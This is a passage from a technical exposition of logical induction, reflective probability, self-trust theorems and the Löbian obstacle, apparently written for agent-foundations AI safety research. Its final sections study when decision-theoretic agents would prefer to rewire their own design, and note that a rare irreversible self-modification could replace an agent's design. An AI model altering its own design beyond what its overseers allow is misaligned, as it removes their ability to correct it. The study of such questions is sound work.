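Suppose the trader buys a share of φ₅ for $0.60 on day 5, and the deductive process lists φ₅ on day 4,000. The trader gains $0.40. It buys no shares of φ₆ to φ₄₀₀₀, even if some of them were cheap. If φ₄₀₁₀ costs $0.85 on day 4,010, the trader buys a share and eventually gains $0.15.

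Each completed purchase gains at least $0.10, so after a thousand of them the trader has made at least $100. It never holds more than one share whose value is still in doubt, and that share cost less than $0.90, so its net worth never falls below −$0.90. The trader therefore exploits the prices, which is impossible if they come from a logical inductor. The same argument works for any price below $1, so Pₙ(φₙ) must tend to 1. If Γ refutes every φₙ, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 0, by a similar argument with a trader that sells shares instead of buying them.

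This trader needs two changes to satisfy the restrictions. First, its rule is discontinuous, because it buys a whole share just below $0.90 and nothing at $0.90. It can instead buy a whole share at $0.90 or less, nothing at $0.95 or more, and a proportionate fraction in between, while keeping its total of unproved shares at one or less. It then gains at least $0.05 per share. The total number of shares it buys is still unlimited. If the total were limited, there would be a day after which the trader bought less than half a share in all. But once the deductive process had established the theorems whose shares the trader bought before that day, the trader would have room for at least half a share and would buy that much the next time the price fell below $0.90.

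The second change is a time limit on checking whether Dₙ already settles an earlier sentence, since a full check might take longer than the trader is allowed. On day n, the trader gives each check only n steps, and it treats a sentence as unproved until some check finishes. This may delay its next purchase by a long time, but the delay does no harm, because the definition of exploitation includes no deadline for profits.

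Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although Γ cannot prove that it does so on every input. For each n, Γ can prove "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" by tracing the program's run. These sentences are easy to write, so the inductor's probability for the nth one on day n tends to 1, even if the program takes millions of years to finish on that input. The inductor may be unable to predict which of the three outputs will appear, but its probabilities for them will add up to nearly 1.

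"Logical Induction" compares this process to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who insisted on rigour, came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. After Hardy has verified enough of Ramanujan's claims, he starts to trust new ones that he cannot prove. In the same way, the inductor comes to trust a program that writes true sentences without proofs once the deductive process has confirmed enough of them.

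The inductor also learns to believe sentences later in the list than φₙ by day n. The even-numbered and odd-numbered sentences each form a list of theorems that a program can write quickly, so the inductor learns to believe φ₂ₙ and φ₂ₙ₊₁ by day n. By similar reasoning, it learns to believe the sentences with index n² or n³ by then. Its confidence also lasts, since the lowest price of φₙ on any day from n onwards tends to 1 too.

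### Belief in finitary consistency

We can now apply provability induction to Γ itself. Let f be any computable function, and consider the sentences Con(Γ)(f(1)), Con(Γ)(f(2)), and so on. The nth sentence is the claim that Γ has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols. Suppose Γ is consistent and can represent computable functions, as PA can. Provability induction then requires two things:

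- **Every sentence on the list is a theorem of Γ.** As before, Γ can prove each one by checking every candidate.
- **A program can write the sentences quickly.** The sentence contains a description of the program for f and the number n, but not the value f(n).

The second point allows f to grow very fast. If f(n) is 2 to the power 2ⁿ, then f(100) has about 10³⁰ binary digits, so no trader could write it out in time on day 100. But a trader can write the expression "2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰" in a few symbols without calculating its value.

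Provability induction therefore implies that Pₙ(Con(Γ)(f(n))) tends to 1 for every computable f, a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call belief in finitistic consistency. An inductor over PA learns to believe that PA has no proof of a contradiction with 2ⁿ or fewer symbols. It learns the same when the bound is F(n), where F is the function used to define slow consistency, because PA only has to calculate each particular value of F.

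The inductor gets ahead of the deductive process here. If Dₙ contains the theorems of PA with proofs of at most n symbols, then by the lower bound on proof lengths, the day on which Con(PA)(2ⁿ) first appears grows exponentially with n. For large enough n, the inductor assigns it a high probability by day n.

We can picture f as a series of searches for a contradiction in Γ, each going further than the last. A trader who expects these searches to fail buys shares in Con(Γ)(f(n)) whenever they are too cheap, and collects $1 each time the deductive process confirms that a search has failed. The prices have to rise until this trade is no longer profitable.

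The theorem assumes that Γ is consistent, so it gives no reassurance to someone who doubts this. If Γ is inconsistent, the deductive process eventually lists sentences that contradict one another, and from then on no world is plausible. The criterion then counts a trader's net worth only on the finitely many days before that, so the net worth is bounded whatever the prices are. Every computable sequence of prices therefore meets the criterion, including sequences that express complete confidence in Γ.

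The same argument applies to other theories. If Γ′ is any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, Γ can prove each Con(Γ′)(f(n)) by calculation, so the inductor comes to believe these sentences too. This holds even if Γ′ is much stronger than Γ. For example, if ZFC is consistent, an inductor over PA learns to trust ZFC's finitary consistency, although PA does not even have a selector proof that ZFC is consistent.

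The inductor learns to trust that a theory is consistent, not that it is sound. If PA is consistent, an inductor over PA also learns to expect that the unsound theory PA + ¬Con(PA) has no proof of a contradiction within f(n) symbols.

### Telling consistent theories from inconsistent ones

Garrabrant and colleagues call these two theorems "unimpressive" by themselves. The learner that assigns probability 1 to consistency until a contradiction turns up satisfies both without learning anything.

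This learner is weak at judging a sequence of theories. Suppose a program writes out inconsistent theories Γ′₁, Γ′₂, Γ′₃, …, each taking much longer to refute than the one before. The learner eventually rejects each of them, but for every n, it may still accept the nth theory on day n. It trusts each new theory as much as the last, however many have already been refuted.

A third theorem shows that a logical inductor learns to recognize inconsistent theories. If a program can write the nth theory, Γ′ₙ, in time polynomial in n, and all the theories are inconsistent, then Pₙ("Γ′ₙ is inconsistent") tends to 1. Γ proves each of these sentences, because a proof of a contradiction in Γ′ₙ can be encoded and verified in Γ. Provability induction therefore applies, however long the proofs of contradiction are.

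Suppose a program quickly writes out other programs p₁, p₂, p₃, …, all of which halt, though many take an enormous number of steps. Adding the false axiom "pₙ never halts" to Q gives an inconsistent theory, Γ′ₙ. The presuming learner has to find a contradiction in each theory before it distrusts that theory. The logical inductor learns from the inconsistency of earlier theories, and comes to distrust the next one as soon as it appears.

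The inductor can also use a proof that a theory is inconsistent, even if the proof does not display a contradiction. An example is the earlier theory PA + ¬G(10ⁿ), where G(N) amounts to "G(N) has no PA-proof with N or fewer symbols". If PA is consistent, every proof of a contradiction in this theory is enormously long, so the presuming learner accepts the theory for a very long time. But PA has a short proof that the theory is inconsistent, and an inductor over PA can learn from it. The proof is that if G(10ⁿ) is false, then by definition it has a PA-proof, and if it is true, PA can prove it by checking every candidate proof with 10ⁿ or fewer symbols. Either way PA proves G(10ⁿ), so adding its negation produces a contradiction.

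The third theorem would also be easy to satisfy in isolation, by calling every theory inconsistent. The difficult part is to separate the two kinds of theory, and bounded claims provide a clear test. Suppose on day n we ask whether Γ′ₙ is free of contradictions with f(n) or fewer symbols:

| Theories on the list | Logical inductor's probability on day n | Presuming learner's probability on day n |
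| --- | --- | --- |
| All consistent | Tends to 1 | 1 |
| All have a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols | Tends to 0 | 1, unless its search has already reached the contradiction |

The first row holds because Γ proves all of its sentences, and the second because Γ refutes all of its sentences. If a list contains both kinds of theory and a fast program can tell which is which, a trader can use that program, so the inductor learns to separate them. If no fast program can do this, these theorems give no guarantee about the list. The inductor does not decide the consistency of every theory, because no program can.

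### Programs that never halt

Questions about consistency are a special case of questions about whether programs halt. Garrabrant and colleagues prove three theorems about lists of programs. As before, there must be a program that can write the nth item on the list in time polynomial in n.

| Programs on the list | Sentence about the nth program | Probability on day n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All halt | "It halts" | Tends to 1 |
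| None halt, and Γ proves this for each one | "It halts" | Tends to 0 |
| None halt, but Γ may be unable to prove this | "It halts within f(n) steps", for any computable f | Tends to 0 |

All three follow from provability induction. If a program halts, the steps of its run give a proof in Γ that it halts. If it does not halt within f(n) steps, its first f(n) steps give a proof in Γ that it does not halt within that time. The programs may be extremely slow, since the trader only has to write them down, not run them.

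The third row covers programs for which Γ can prove neither that they halt nor that they run forever. The inductor never becomes certain that such a program runs forever, but it stops expecting the program to halt within any computable time. It treats some programs that halt after a very long time the same way before they halt, because no general method can distinguish them from programs that run forever.

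*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) derives trust in finitary consistency from this third result. Every entry on the list is the same program, which searches Γ's proofs for a contradiction. If Γ is consistent, the search never halts, so the inductor's probability that it halts within f(n) steps tends to 0. For PA, we could use Matthew House's 372-state machine. If it runs forever, an inductor over PA learns not to expect it to halt within 2ⁿ steps, or any other computable number of steps.

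These results are about particular computations, not about the consistency of the axioms, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge. The inductor becomes confident that each search of limited length for a contradiction will fail, but its probability for the general sentence Con(Γ) does not tend to 1.

### Learning and proof compared

Both proof and logical induction can lead a reasoner to accept Con(PA)(2ⁿ), but they do so differently.

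| | Proof in PA | Logical induction over PA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it takes in | PA's axioms and rules | The theorems listed so far |
| How it reaches the claim | It derives the claim from the axioms, either by checking every candidate or by using a partial truth definition | Traders profit from the pattern in earlier claims until the price is close to 1 |
| What it puts out | A theorem, which stays proved | A probability, which may change the next day |
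| When it reaches the claim | When the proof is complete, and the shortest proof grows exponentially with n | By day n, for all large enough n |
| What it guarantees about one particular n | The claim is true if PA is sound | Nothing, because the guarantee concerns the limit |

The inductor has no definition of truth and no built-in understanding of proofs. It treats each sentence that begins with "there exists" as an unanalysed unit, and "for all" as an abbreviation for "there is no exception". The deductive process might supply only the facts that at least one of sentences 92,305 and 19,666 is true and that sentence 8,517 is false. Whatever the inductor learns about PA's consistency comes from traders whose strategies happen to fit such facts.

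Löb's theorem does not prevent the inductor from learning to trust Γ, because it restricts what a theory can prove. The inductor's probabilities are not theorems, and it adds no theorems to Γ. Γ can already prove each claim Con(Γ)(f(n)), and the inductor only comes to believe these claims sooner than it would by waiting for the proofs.

The trader in provability induction also never relies on □φ → φ, the assumption in Löb's proof. It buys a share of φₙ because earlier sentences on the list turned out to be theorems, and the share becomes worth $1 only when the deductive process establishes φₙ itself, not just that a proof of φₙ exists. Garrabrant and colleagues (2017) therefore treat the inductor's trust in its deductive process as a weaker, finitary substitute for the schema □φ → φ.

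The substitute helps with some of the decisions that the Löbian obstacle blocks or makes computationally demanding. An agent A that acts only on proofs can approve of B, which prints primes after finding PA-proofs of limited length, once A has proved Con(PA)(m) for a suitable m. If A instead acts on probabilities from a logical inductor, it can approve of B once the probability of Con(PA)(m) is high enough, without waiting for the proof. But if B may use proofs of any length, A needs a high probability for the general sentence Con(PA), which high probabilities for the bounded claims do not guarantee.

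## Trusting one's own future probabilities

A logical inductor over PA learns to trust bounded claims about PA's consistency, but many of its beliefs do not come from PA's proofs. For example, if no fast program can predict distant digits of π, it learns to assign about 10% probability to "the nth digit of π is 7". A reasoner that plans to act on next week's beliefs, or to build a successor of its own design, has to trust the whole process that produces the beliefs, as well as the theory behind it.

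This kind of trust is a belief about the reasoner's own probabilities, so the reasoner needs a language that can describe them. Such a language also contains sentences that refer to their own probability, which resemble the self-referential sentences that Gödel, Tarski and Löb used.

### A probability function that describes itself

By Tarski's theorem, no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. In "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a language can still describe the probabilities of its own sentences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which hosted the work, called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem in its announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013).

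Let T be a theory such as PA, and add a symbol P to its language so that we can write sentences like "P(φ) is between 0.6 and 0.8". The reasoner's probabilities must be coherent, which means that they come from a distribution over the models of T, like those of the reasoner that obeys all the laws of probability. They must also satisfy a reflection condition. For every sentence φ, including sentences that contain P, and all fractions a and b:

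if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

A reasoner that gives φ a probability of 0.7 is therefore certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, between 0.6999 and 0.7001, and so on.

We might also want the converse, that the reasoner is certain of such a claim only if it is true. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* shows why this is impossible. Let G be a sentence for which T proves G ↔ P(G) < 1. If P(G) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of that and therefore of G, so P(G) would be 1, a contradiction. So P(G) is 1, which means the reasoner is certain of G and therefore of the false claim that P(G) < 1.

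The reflection condition allows this mistake, which its converse would forbid. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) explains that the Knower paradox forces a similar choice on theories of truth, which must give up either necessitation or factivity, the counterpart of the truth axiom for knowledge. Christiano and colleagues keep necessitation, since every theorem of T has probability 1, and give up factivity.

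### How a fixed point satisfies the condition

The proof that suitable probabilities exist has three steps:

1. Take any coherent assignment of probabilities that gives T's theorems probability 1. List all the true sentences "a < P(φ) < b" about it.
2. Collect every coherent assignment that is certain of all the sentences on this list. At least one exists, because we can take a model of T and let the symbol P stand for the assignment we started with.
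3. Apply Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to rules that lead from each point to a set of points. It shows that some assignment belongs to the set collected for it. This assignment is certain of its own description, so it satisfies the reflection condition.

Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) discusses a probabilistic liar sentence: "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Suppose we start with an assignment that gives it 20%. Since 20% is less than 30%, any assignment that treats this starting value as certain must give the sentence 100%. If we start with 50%, the same reasoning gives 0%, so neither starting assignment is a fixed point.

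If we start with exactly 30%, the list contains only claims such as "the probability is between 29.99% and 30.01%". These claims do not settle whether the probability is below 30%, so the new assignment may give the sentence any probability, including 30%. At this fixed point, the reasoner thinks there is a 30% chance that its probability is slightly below 30% and a 70% chance that it is not.

### What the reasoner gives up

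The reasoner cannot always know its exact probabilities, and it also has to believe in non-standard numbers. For the sentence G above, the reasoner is certain that P(G) is below 1 but greater than 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, so the gap between P(G) and 1 must be positive but smaller than every positive ordinary fraction. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses this argument to prove that any coherent assignment satisfying the reflection condition gives probability zero to the standard interpretations of its language.

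The reasoner can still avoid false beliefs about ordinary arithmetic, because a suitable assignment exists even when T contains every arithmetical truth that does not mention P. The result also depends on countable additivity, the rule that lets us combine infinitely many certainties into one. The same post constructs a measure that does not obey this rule, is confined to standard interpretations, and satisfies a version of reflection.

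The reasoner also cannot be certain that it satisfies the reflection condition for every sentence, even though it does. If it were certain, it would apply the condition to G and conclude that if P(G) < 1, then it is certain that P(G) < 1, and so P(G) = 1. Since it is certain that P(G) < 1, it would also be certain that P(G) = 1, which is incoherent.

The largest loss is computability. Kakutani's theorem shows that a suitable assignment exists but doesn't give a way to calculate it, and for PA no program can even approximate one to any desired precision. If a program could, we could go through all the sentences in order and add each one or its negation to PA, always keeping the probability of the whole collection above zero. This would produce a consistent theory that decided every sentence and that a program could list, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. Yudkowsky therefore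 wrote in 2013 that resolving the Löbian obstacle would still require a computable version and a demonstration that a self-modifying agent could use it.

### An inductor's beliefs about its present prices

Logical inductors are computable, but their beliefs about themselves become accurate only over time. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be sentences that a program can write quickly, and let Pₙ(φₙ) be the inductor's price for φₙ on day n. The introspection theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues shows that the inductor's probability on day n for the claim "0.6 < Pₙ(φₙ) < 0.8" approaches 1 on days when the price is inside the interval, and 0 on days when it is outside. The theorem does not cover prices within a small margin of either end, but the margin can shrink to zero as n grows.

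A trader can enforce this without calculating the price in advance, because its orders may depend on the day's prices. It buys shares in the claim when φₙ's price is inside the interval and the claim has a low price. Anyone can later check the claim by running the inductor's program, so the deductive process eventually confirms it and the trader profits. The theorem needs a margin because the trader's orders must change continuously with the prices, so it has to reduce them gradually near 0.6 and 0.8.

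The inductor's liar sentences are χ₁, χ₂, χ₃, …, where Γ proves that χₙ is true exactly when Pₙ(χₙ) < p. The price of χₙ on day n tends to p. With p = 0.8, for example, if the price were below 0.79 on infinitely many days, a trader could buy shares on those days, and each would turn out to be worth $1. If it were above 0.81 on infinitely many days, a trader could sell shares that would turn out to be worthless.

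Suppose a friend with a precise brain scanner asks how likely you think this claim is: "At 10 am tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." If you become confident that the claim is true, you make it false, and if you become confident that it is false, you make it true. An inductor's probability for such a claim settles so close to 80% that no efficient trader can predict which side of 80% it will fall on.

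| | Christiano and colleagues' probabilities | A logical inductor's probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of its own probabilities | Within any positive margin, for every sentence | Within a margin that shrinks over time, for lists that a program can write quickly |
| Liar sentence with threshold p | Exactly p | Tends to p |
| Laws of probability | Hold exactly | Hold in the limit |
| Computable | No | Yes |

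### Expecting no change on average

To state what an inductor expects of its later prices, we first define its expectation for a number X between 0 and 1. On day n, this is the average of its probabilities for the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n" and so on up to "X > (n − 1)/n". If n is 100 and the inductor is certain that X is 0.65, the first 65 sentences have probability 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.65.

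Let f(n) be a day later than n that a program can calculate in time polynomial in f(n). The theorem of no expected net update is that the difference between Pₙ(φₙ) and the inductor's expectation on day n for P_f(n)(φₙ) tends to zero. The inductor can still expect the price to change. If it gives a 10% probability to a certain digit being 7 and knows that it will have calculated the digit by day f(n), it expects the price on that day to be 1 with probability 10% and 0 with probability 90%, which gives an average of 10%, its present price.

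If today's price of φₙ differed from the inductor's expectation of its later price, a trader could profit from the gap. Suppose the price is $0.50 and the expectation is 0.60. The trader buys a share of φₙ and sells 1/n of a share in each of the sentences that define the expectation, which brings in $0.60. On day f(n) it sells its share of φₙ at that day's price. The fractional shares it sold will cost it almost exactly the same amount once the deductive process has settled them, so it keeps about $0.10 whatever the later price is.

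### Exact and blurred access

A reasoner with self-trust should also defer to its later beliefs. Roughly, given that it will later assign φ a probability above p, it should now assign φ a probability of at least p. For example, if it learns that it will be 95% confident of a conjecture next year, it should be at least 95% confident today.

This rule fails if the reasoner can refer to its exact later probabilities. Let φ be the sentence "on day f(n), I will assign this sentence a probability below 0.5". Given that the later probability is 0.5 or more, φ is false, so the reasoner should now give it probability 0. Deferring to its later self would be a mistake here, because knowing that the later probability is 0.5 or more already settles whether φ is true.

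Garrabrant and colleagues' self-trust theorem therefore blurs the condition. Instead of a sharp cut-off at p, it uses a weight w that is 0 when the later price is p or less, 1 when the price is above p + δ, and rises steadily in between. Let "the truth of φ" be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Apart from an error that tends to zero, the inductor's expectations then satisfy

expectation of (truth of φ × w) ≥ p × expectation of w.

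Suppose, for the same φ, that the later price is equally likely to be 0.49999, which makes φ true, or 0.50001, which makes it false. Let p be 0.495 and δ be 0.01, so the weight rises from 0 to 1 between 0.495 and 0.505. The lower price then has a weight of 0.499 and the higher one 0.501, whereas a sharp cutoff between them would give weights of 0 and 1. The weighted probability of φ is 0.499 / (0.499 + 0.501) = 0.499, which is above 0.495, as the theorem requires.

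The theorem follows from a more general version of no expected net update. For any weight w that depends continuously on the prices on day f(n), the expected value of w times the truth value of φ is approximately the expected value of w times the later price of φ. A trader enforces this by trading w shares on day f(n), which is possible only if w changes continuously with the prices. The blurred weight w above is positive only when the later price is above p, so the later price times w is at least p times w.

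Dividing both sides by the expectation of w gives the rule about conditional probabilities, but this is useful only if that expectation does not tend to zero. If the inductor assigns a probability near zero to its price for φ ever rising above 0.95, both sides are close to zero and the theorem's error term may be larger than either. The inductor's conditional probability for φ, given that its price does rise above 0.95, could then be almost anything.

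Self-trust also doesn't guarantee truth. If PA is consistent, there is a logical inductor over the unsound theory PA + ¬Con(PA), and the self-trust theorem applies to it. The inductor learns to assign the false sentence ¬Con(PA) a probability close to 1, expects to keep doing so, and defers to its later probability for that sentence.

### Trust in the limit of the prices

These theorems concern a later day that a program can calculate. An inductor's prices for each sentence φ also approach a limit, P∞(φ), which is in effect the probability it would assign after unlimited computation. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asked whether some inductor over PA trusts this limit. He required PA to prove that P∞(φ) exists and lies between 0 and 1, and the inductor's expectation for P∞(φ) to come to agree with its present price.

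The usual proof that the limit exists assumes that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. One remedy is to add a rule to the inductor that sets all prices to 0 forever if the deductive process ever produces a contradiction. If PA is consistent, the rule never takes effect and the prices stay the same. But PA can now prove that the limit exists, because the usual argument works if PA is consistent and every price ends up at 0 if it is not.

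This inductor meets the first condition but fails the second. Its price for 1 + 1 = 2 tends to 1. PA proves that the limit of this price is 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, so the inductor's expectation for the limit tends to its probability that PA is consistent.

That probability stays below 1 because a logical inductor never becomes certain of a sentence its theory leaves undecided. If the price of such a sentence fell towards 0, a trader with $1 could buy one share when the price fell below $0.50, another below $0.25, another below $0.125, and so on. It would never spend more than $1, but it would collect an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 in some plausible world. The price of ¬Con(PA) therefore stays above some positive number, and the price of Con(PA) stays below 1. Because the inductor is uncertain whether PA is consistent, it is also uncertain about its own final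 opinions.

A comment on Garrabrant's post proposes a different emergency rule. If the deductive process finds a contradiction, it stops listing PA's theorems and then adds only sentences consistent with what it has already accepted. PA can prove that this process always describes a consistent set of sentences, but not that the set includes PA's theorems. Feferman's definition of PA's axioms used a similar consistency test.

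The commenter tried to show that an inductor with this rule trusts its limit, but later withdrew a key step and wrote that the construction seemed to be broken. PA can prove that the price eventually stays within any given distance of its limit, but this does not give a particular day from which PA can prove that the price stays that close. The ordinary self-trust theorems avoid this problem because anyone can calculate the price on day f(n) and use it to settle the bets.

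### Estimates based on arguments

An inductor's confidence in an unproved claim comes from its record on similar claims, and it can't give a reason for that confidence. In "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a different kind of reasoner, called a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it, and returns an estimate that further arguments can change. Until an argument shows that two quantities are related, it treats them as unrelated and estimates the average of their product by multiplying their averages.

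Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near n, about one number in ln n is prime. If whether n is prime were independent of whether n + 2 is prime, about one pair in (ln n)² would be twin primes, and there would be infinitely many such pairs. The two are related, because n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even, and accounting for this improves the estimate.

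Such an estimator could let a reasoner judge its unproved conclusions by the arguments for them. But Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed coherence properties that no known estimator had, and left open whether any estimator could accept the intuitively valid arguments without also accepting spurious ones. They therefore offered no self-trust theorem comparable to the logical inductor's.

### Why the Löbian obstacle does not carry over

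Stuart Armstrong argued in *Probabilistic Löb theorem* (2013) that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Löb's proof relies on the three conditions on provability, and probability need not satisfy them. Suppose □φ means "I assign φ a probability of at least 90%". D2 then fails, because a probability of 90% for ψ and 90% for ψ → φ guarantees only 80% for φ. If □φ instead means "I assign φ a probability of exactly 1", D2 holds but D3 can fail, as it does for Christiano and colleagues' reasoner, which assigns G a probability of 1 while being certain that this probability is below 1.

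The failure of one proof of a probabilistic Löb's theorem leaves open whether there is another. But a commenter on Armstrong's post points out that Christiano and colleagues' probabilities must violate any such theorem. If a sentence φ has probability 0.5, then by reflection the reasoner is certain that P(φ) is below 0.9, so it is also certain of "if P(φ) is at least 0.9, then φ". The theorem would then require it to believe φ, but its probability for φ is only 0.5.

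In this example the reasoner trusts itself only because it knows that the "if" part is false. An agent deciding whether to build a successor does not know what the successor will conclude, so it needs something like the self-trust theorem. Suppose agent A is a logical inductor and its successor B is the same inductor at a later time. B acts only if it is more than 95% confident that its action will achieve the goal. If A expects B to act and the theorem applies, A can be about 95% confident that the goal will be achieved, even if A cannot predict which action B will take. B can reason the same way about its own successor, so the required confidence need not fall with each generation.

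Losing Löb's theorem also has a drawback. Some agents that act on proofs can use the theorem to establish cooperation with one another, and *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* notes that these cooperation results do not carry over directly to agents that act on probabilities.

A more serious difficulty is that an agent has to compare the action it will take with actions it will not take. A comment on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives an example. Let G be true exactly when P(G) < 0.1, so that P(G) is 0.1. Action A pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while action B pays $5. A should be worth about $9. But if the agent is certain that it will choose B, the reflection condition does not restrict its beliefs about what would be true if it chose A. It may believe that G would then probably be true, in which case A looks worse than B and the agent chooses B, as it expected to.

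### When an agent prefers to keep its design

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when agents that maximise expected utility would choose not to modify themselves. By their definition, one agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent responds to its situation in the way it would have wanted to commit to before learning that it was in that situation.

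UDT is used because agents that update on what they observe can want to change their own design. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average. But an agent that has updated on seeing heads gains nothing by paying, so it refuses. Before the toss, such an agent would therefore want to rewrite itself to pay on heads, which a UDT agent does without being rewritten.

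In one version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that it never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification if outcomes depend only on its behaviour. Any such policy produces the same behaviour as some policy without self-modification, so the two are equally good. But because the agent settles everything in advance, it never has to trust a later decision that it cannot predict.

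UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each situation separately, so it can fail to coordinate its choices. Suppose an agent must press a green or a red button on two occasions and cannot remember the first when it reaches the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it will probably press red on the other occasion, it presses red now. It would then have a reason to modify itself to press green both times.

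Demski and colleagues make five assumptions to rule out such cases. Suppose the agent makes one decision today and another tomorrow, and can rewire itself today to force a particular action tomorrow.

| Assumption | Meaning in this example |
| --- | --- |
| Limited self-modification | Rewiring fixes only tomorrow's action, and that action does not involve further rewiring |
| Fine-grained fairness | Rewiring is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire today and taking the same action tomorrow |
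| Faith in joint argmax | If the agent supposes that tomorrow's action will be the one from the best pair of actions, it expects at least the value of that pair |
| Action coordination | The agent is certain that tomorrow's best action, considered separately, is also the one from the best pair |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will take whichever action it then expects to be best, though it need not know which |

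Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to rewire itself. The proof compares the values of its options:

1. By fairness, rewiring is worth as much as some pair of ordinary actions, so it is worth no more than the best pair.
2. By faith in joint argmax, the agent can expect at least the best pair's value by choosing well today and supposing that tomorrow's action will come from that pair.
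3. By the last two assumptions, it is already certain that this will happen, so the supposition changes nothing. The best ordinary action today is therefore worth at least as much as rewiring.

The agent reaches this conclusion without knowing what it will do tomorrow. The Löbian obstacle prevents agents that act on proofs from having this kind of trust. But faith in joint argmax is a strong assumption, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Christiano and colleagues' probabilities could allow this without contradiction, but no program can calculate them.

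### Agents that learn

Logical induction does not fit UDT well, although it would be a natural way to make the result computable. A UDT agent judges its actions by its earliest beliefs, and an inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything. UDT also needs probabilities for everything the agent might observe. For an inductor, this would include its own complete list of prices at a later time, and a sentence describing that list is too long to have a meaningful price.

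Sam Eisenstat proposed addressing the second problem by assigning probabilities to tomorrow's possible price lists so that today's price for each ordinary sentence is exactly the average of its possible prices tomorrow. A change in prices is then ordinary learning from observing which list turned out to be correct. Demski and colleagues point out that an inductor could also meet this requirement by being certain that its prices will never change, so further conditions are needed. They conjecture that suitable conditions exist but don't prove a theorem for such agents.

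An agent can instead learn from rewards. In their theory of bounded inductive rationality (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer describe agents that make repeated decisions using hypotheses, each of which pairs an option with a predicted reward. The agent keeps testing the hypotheses and follows those whose options yield the predicted reward, so it doesn't have to know everything that follows from its beliefs.

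An unsigned manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, applies this theory to self-modification. It first weakens faith in joint argmax to let the agent's expectation fall short of the best pair's value by up to ε. The comparison above then shows that the agent never prefers rewiring by more than ε. This part follows directly from Demski and colleagues' proof.

The manuscript also argues that the average shortfall tends to zero if the agent tries every pair of actions infinitely often but less and less frequently, and if the average reward for each pair stays stable. Such an agent learns the best pair by experience, so it has little to gain from forcing its own later choices. It does not need to try rewiring itself, because fairness lets it learn the value of rewiring from pairs of ordinary actions.

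Even if this argument is correct, it gives weaker protection than the 2025 theorem. An average that tends to zero allows the agent to prefer self-modification on rare occasions, and one irreversible change could replace its design. The argument also keeps the assumption that each modification fixes only one decision. Demski and colleagues expect some restriction of this kind to remain for learning agents, because no agent can observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself in finite time.
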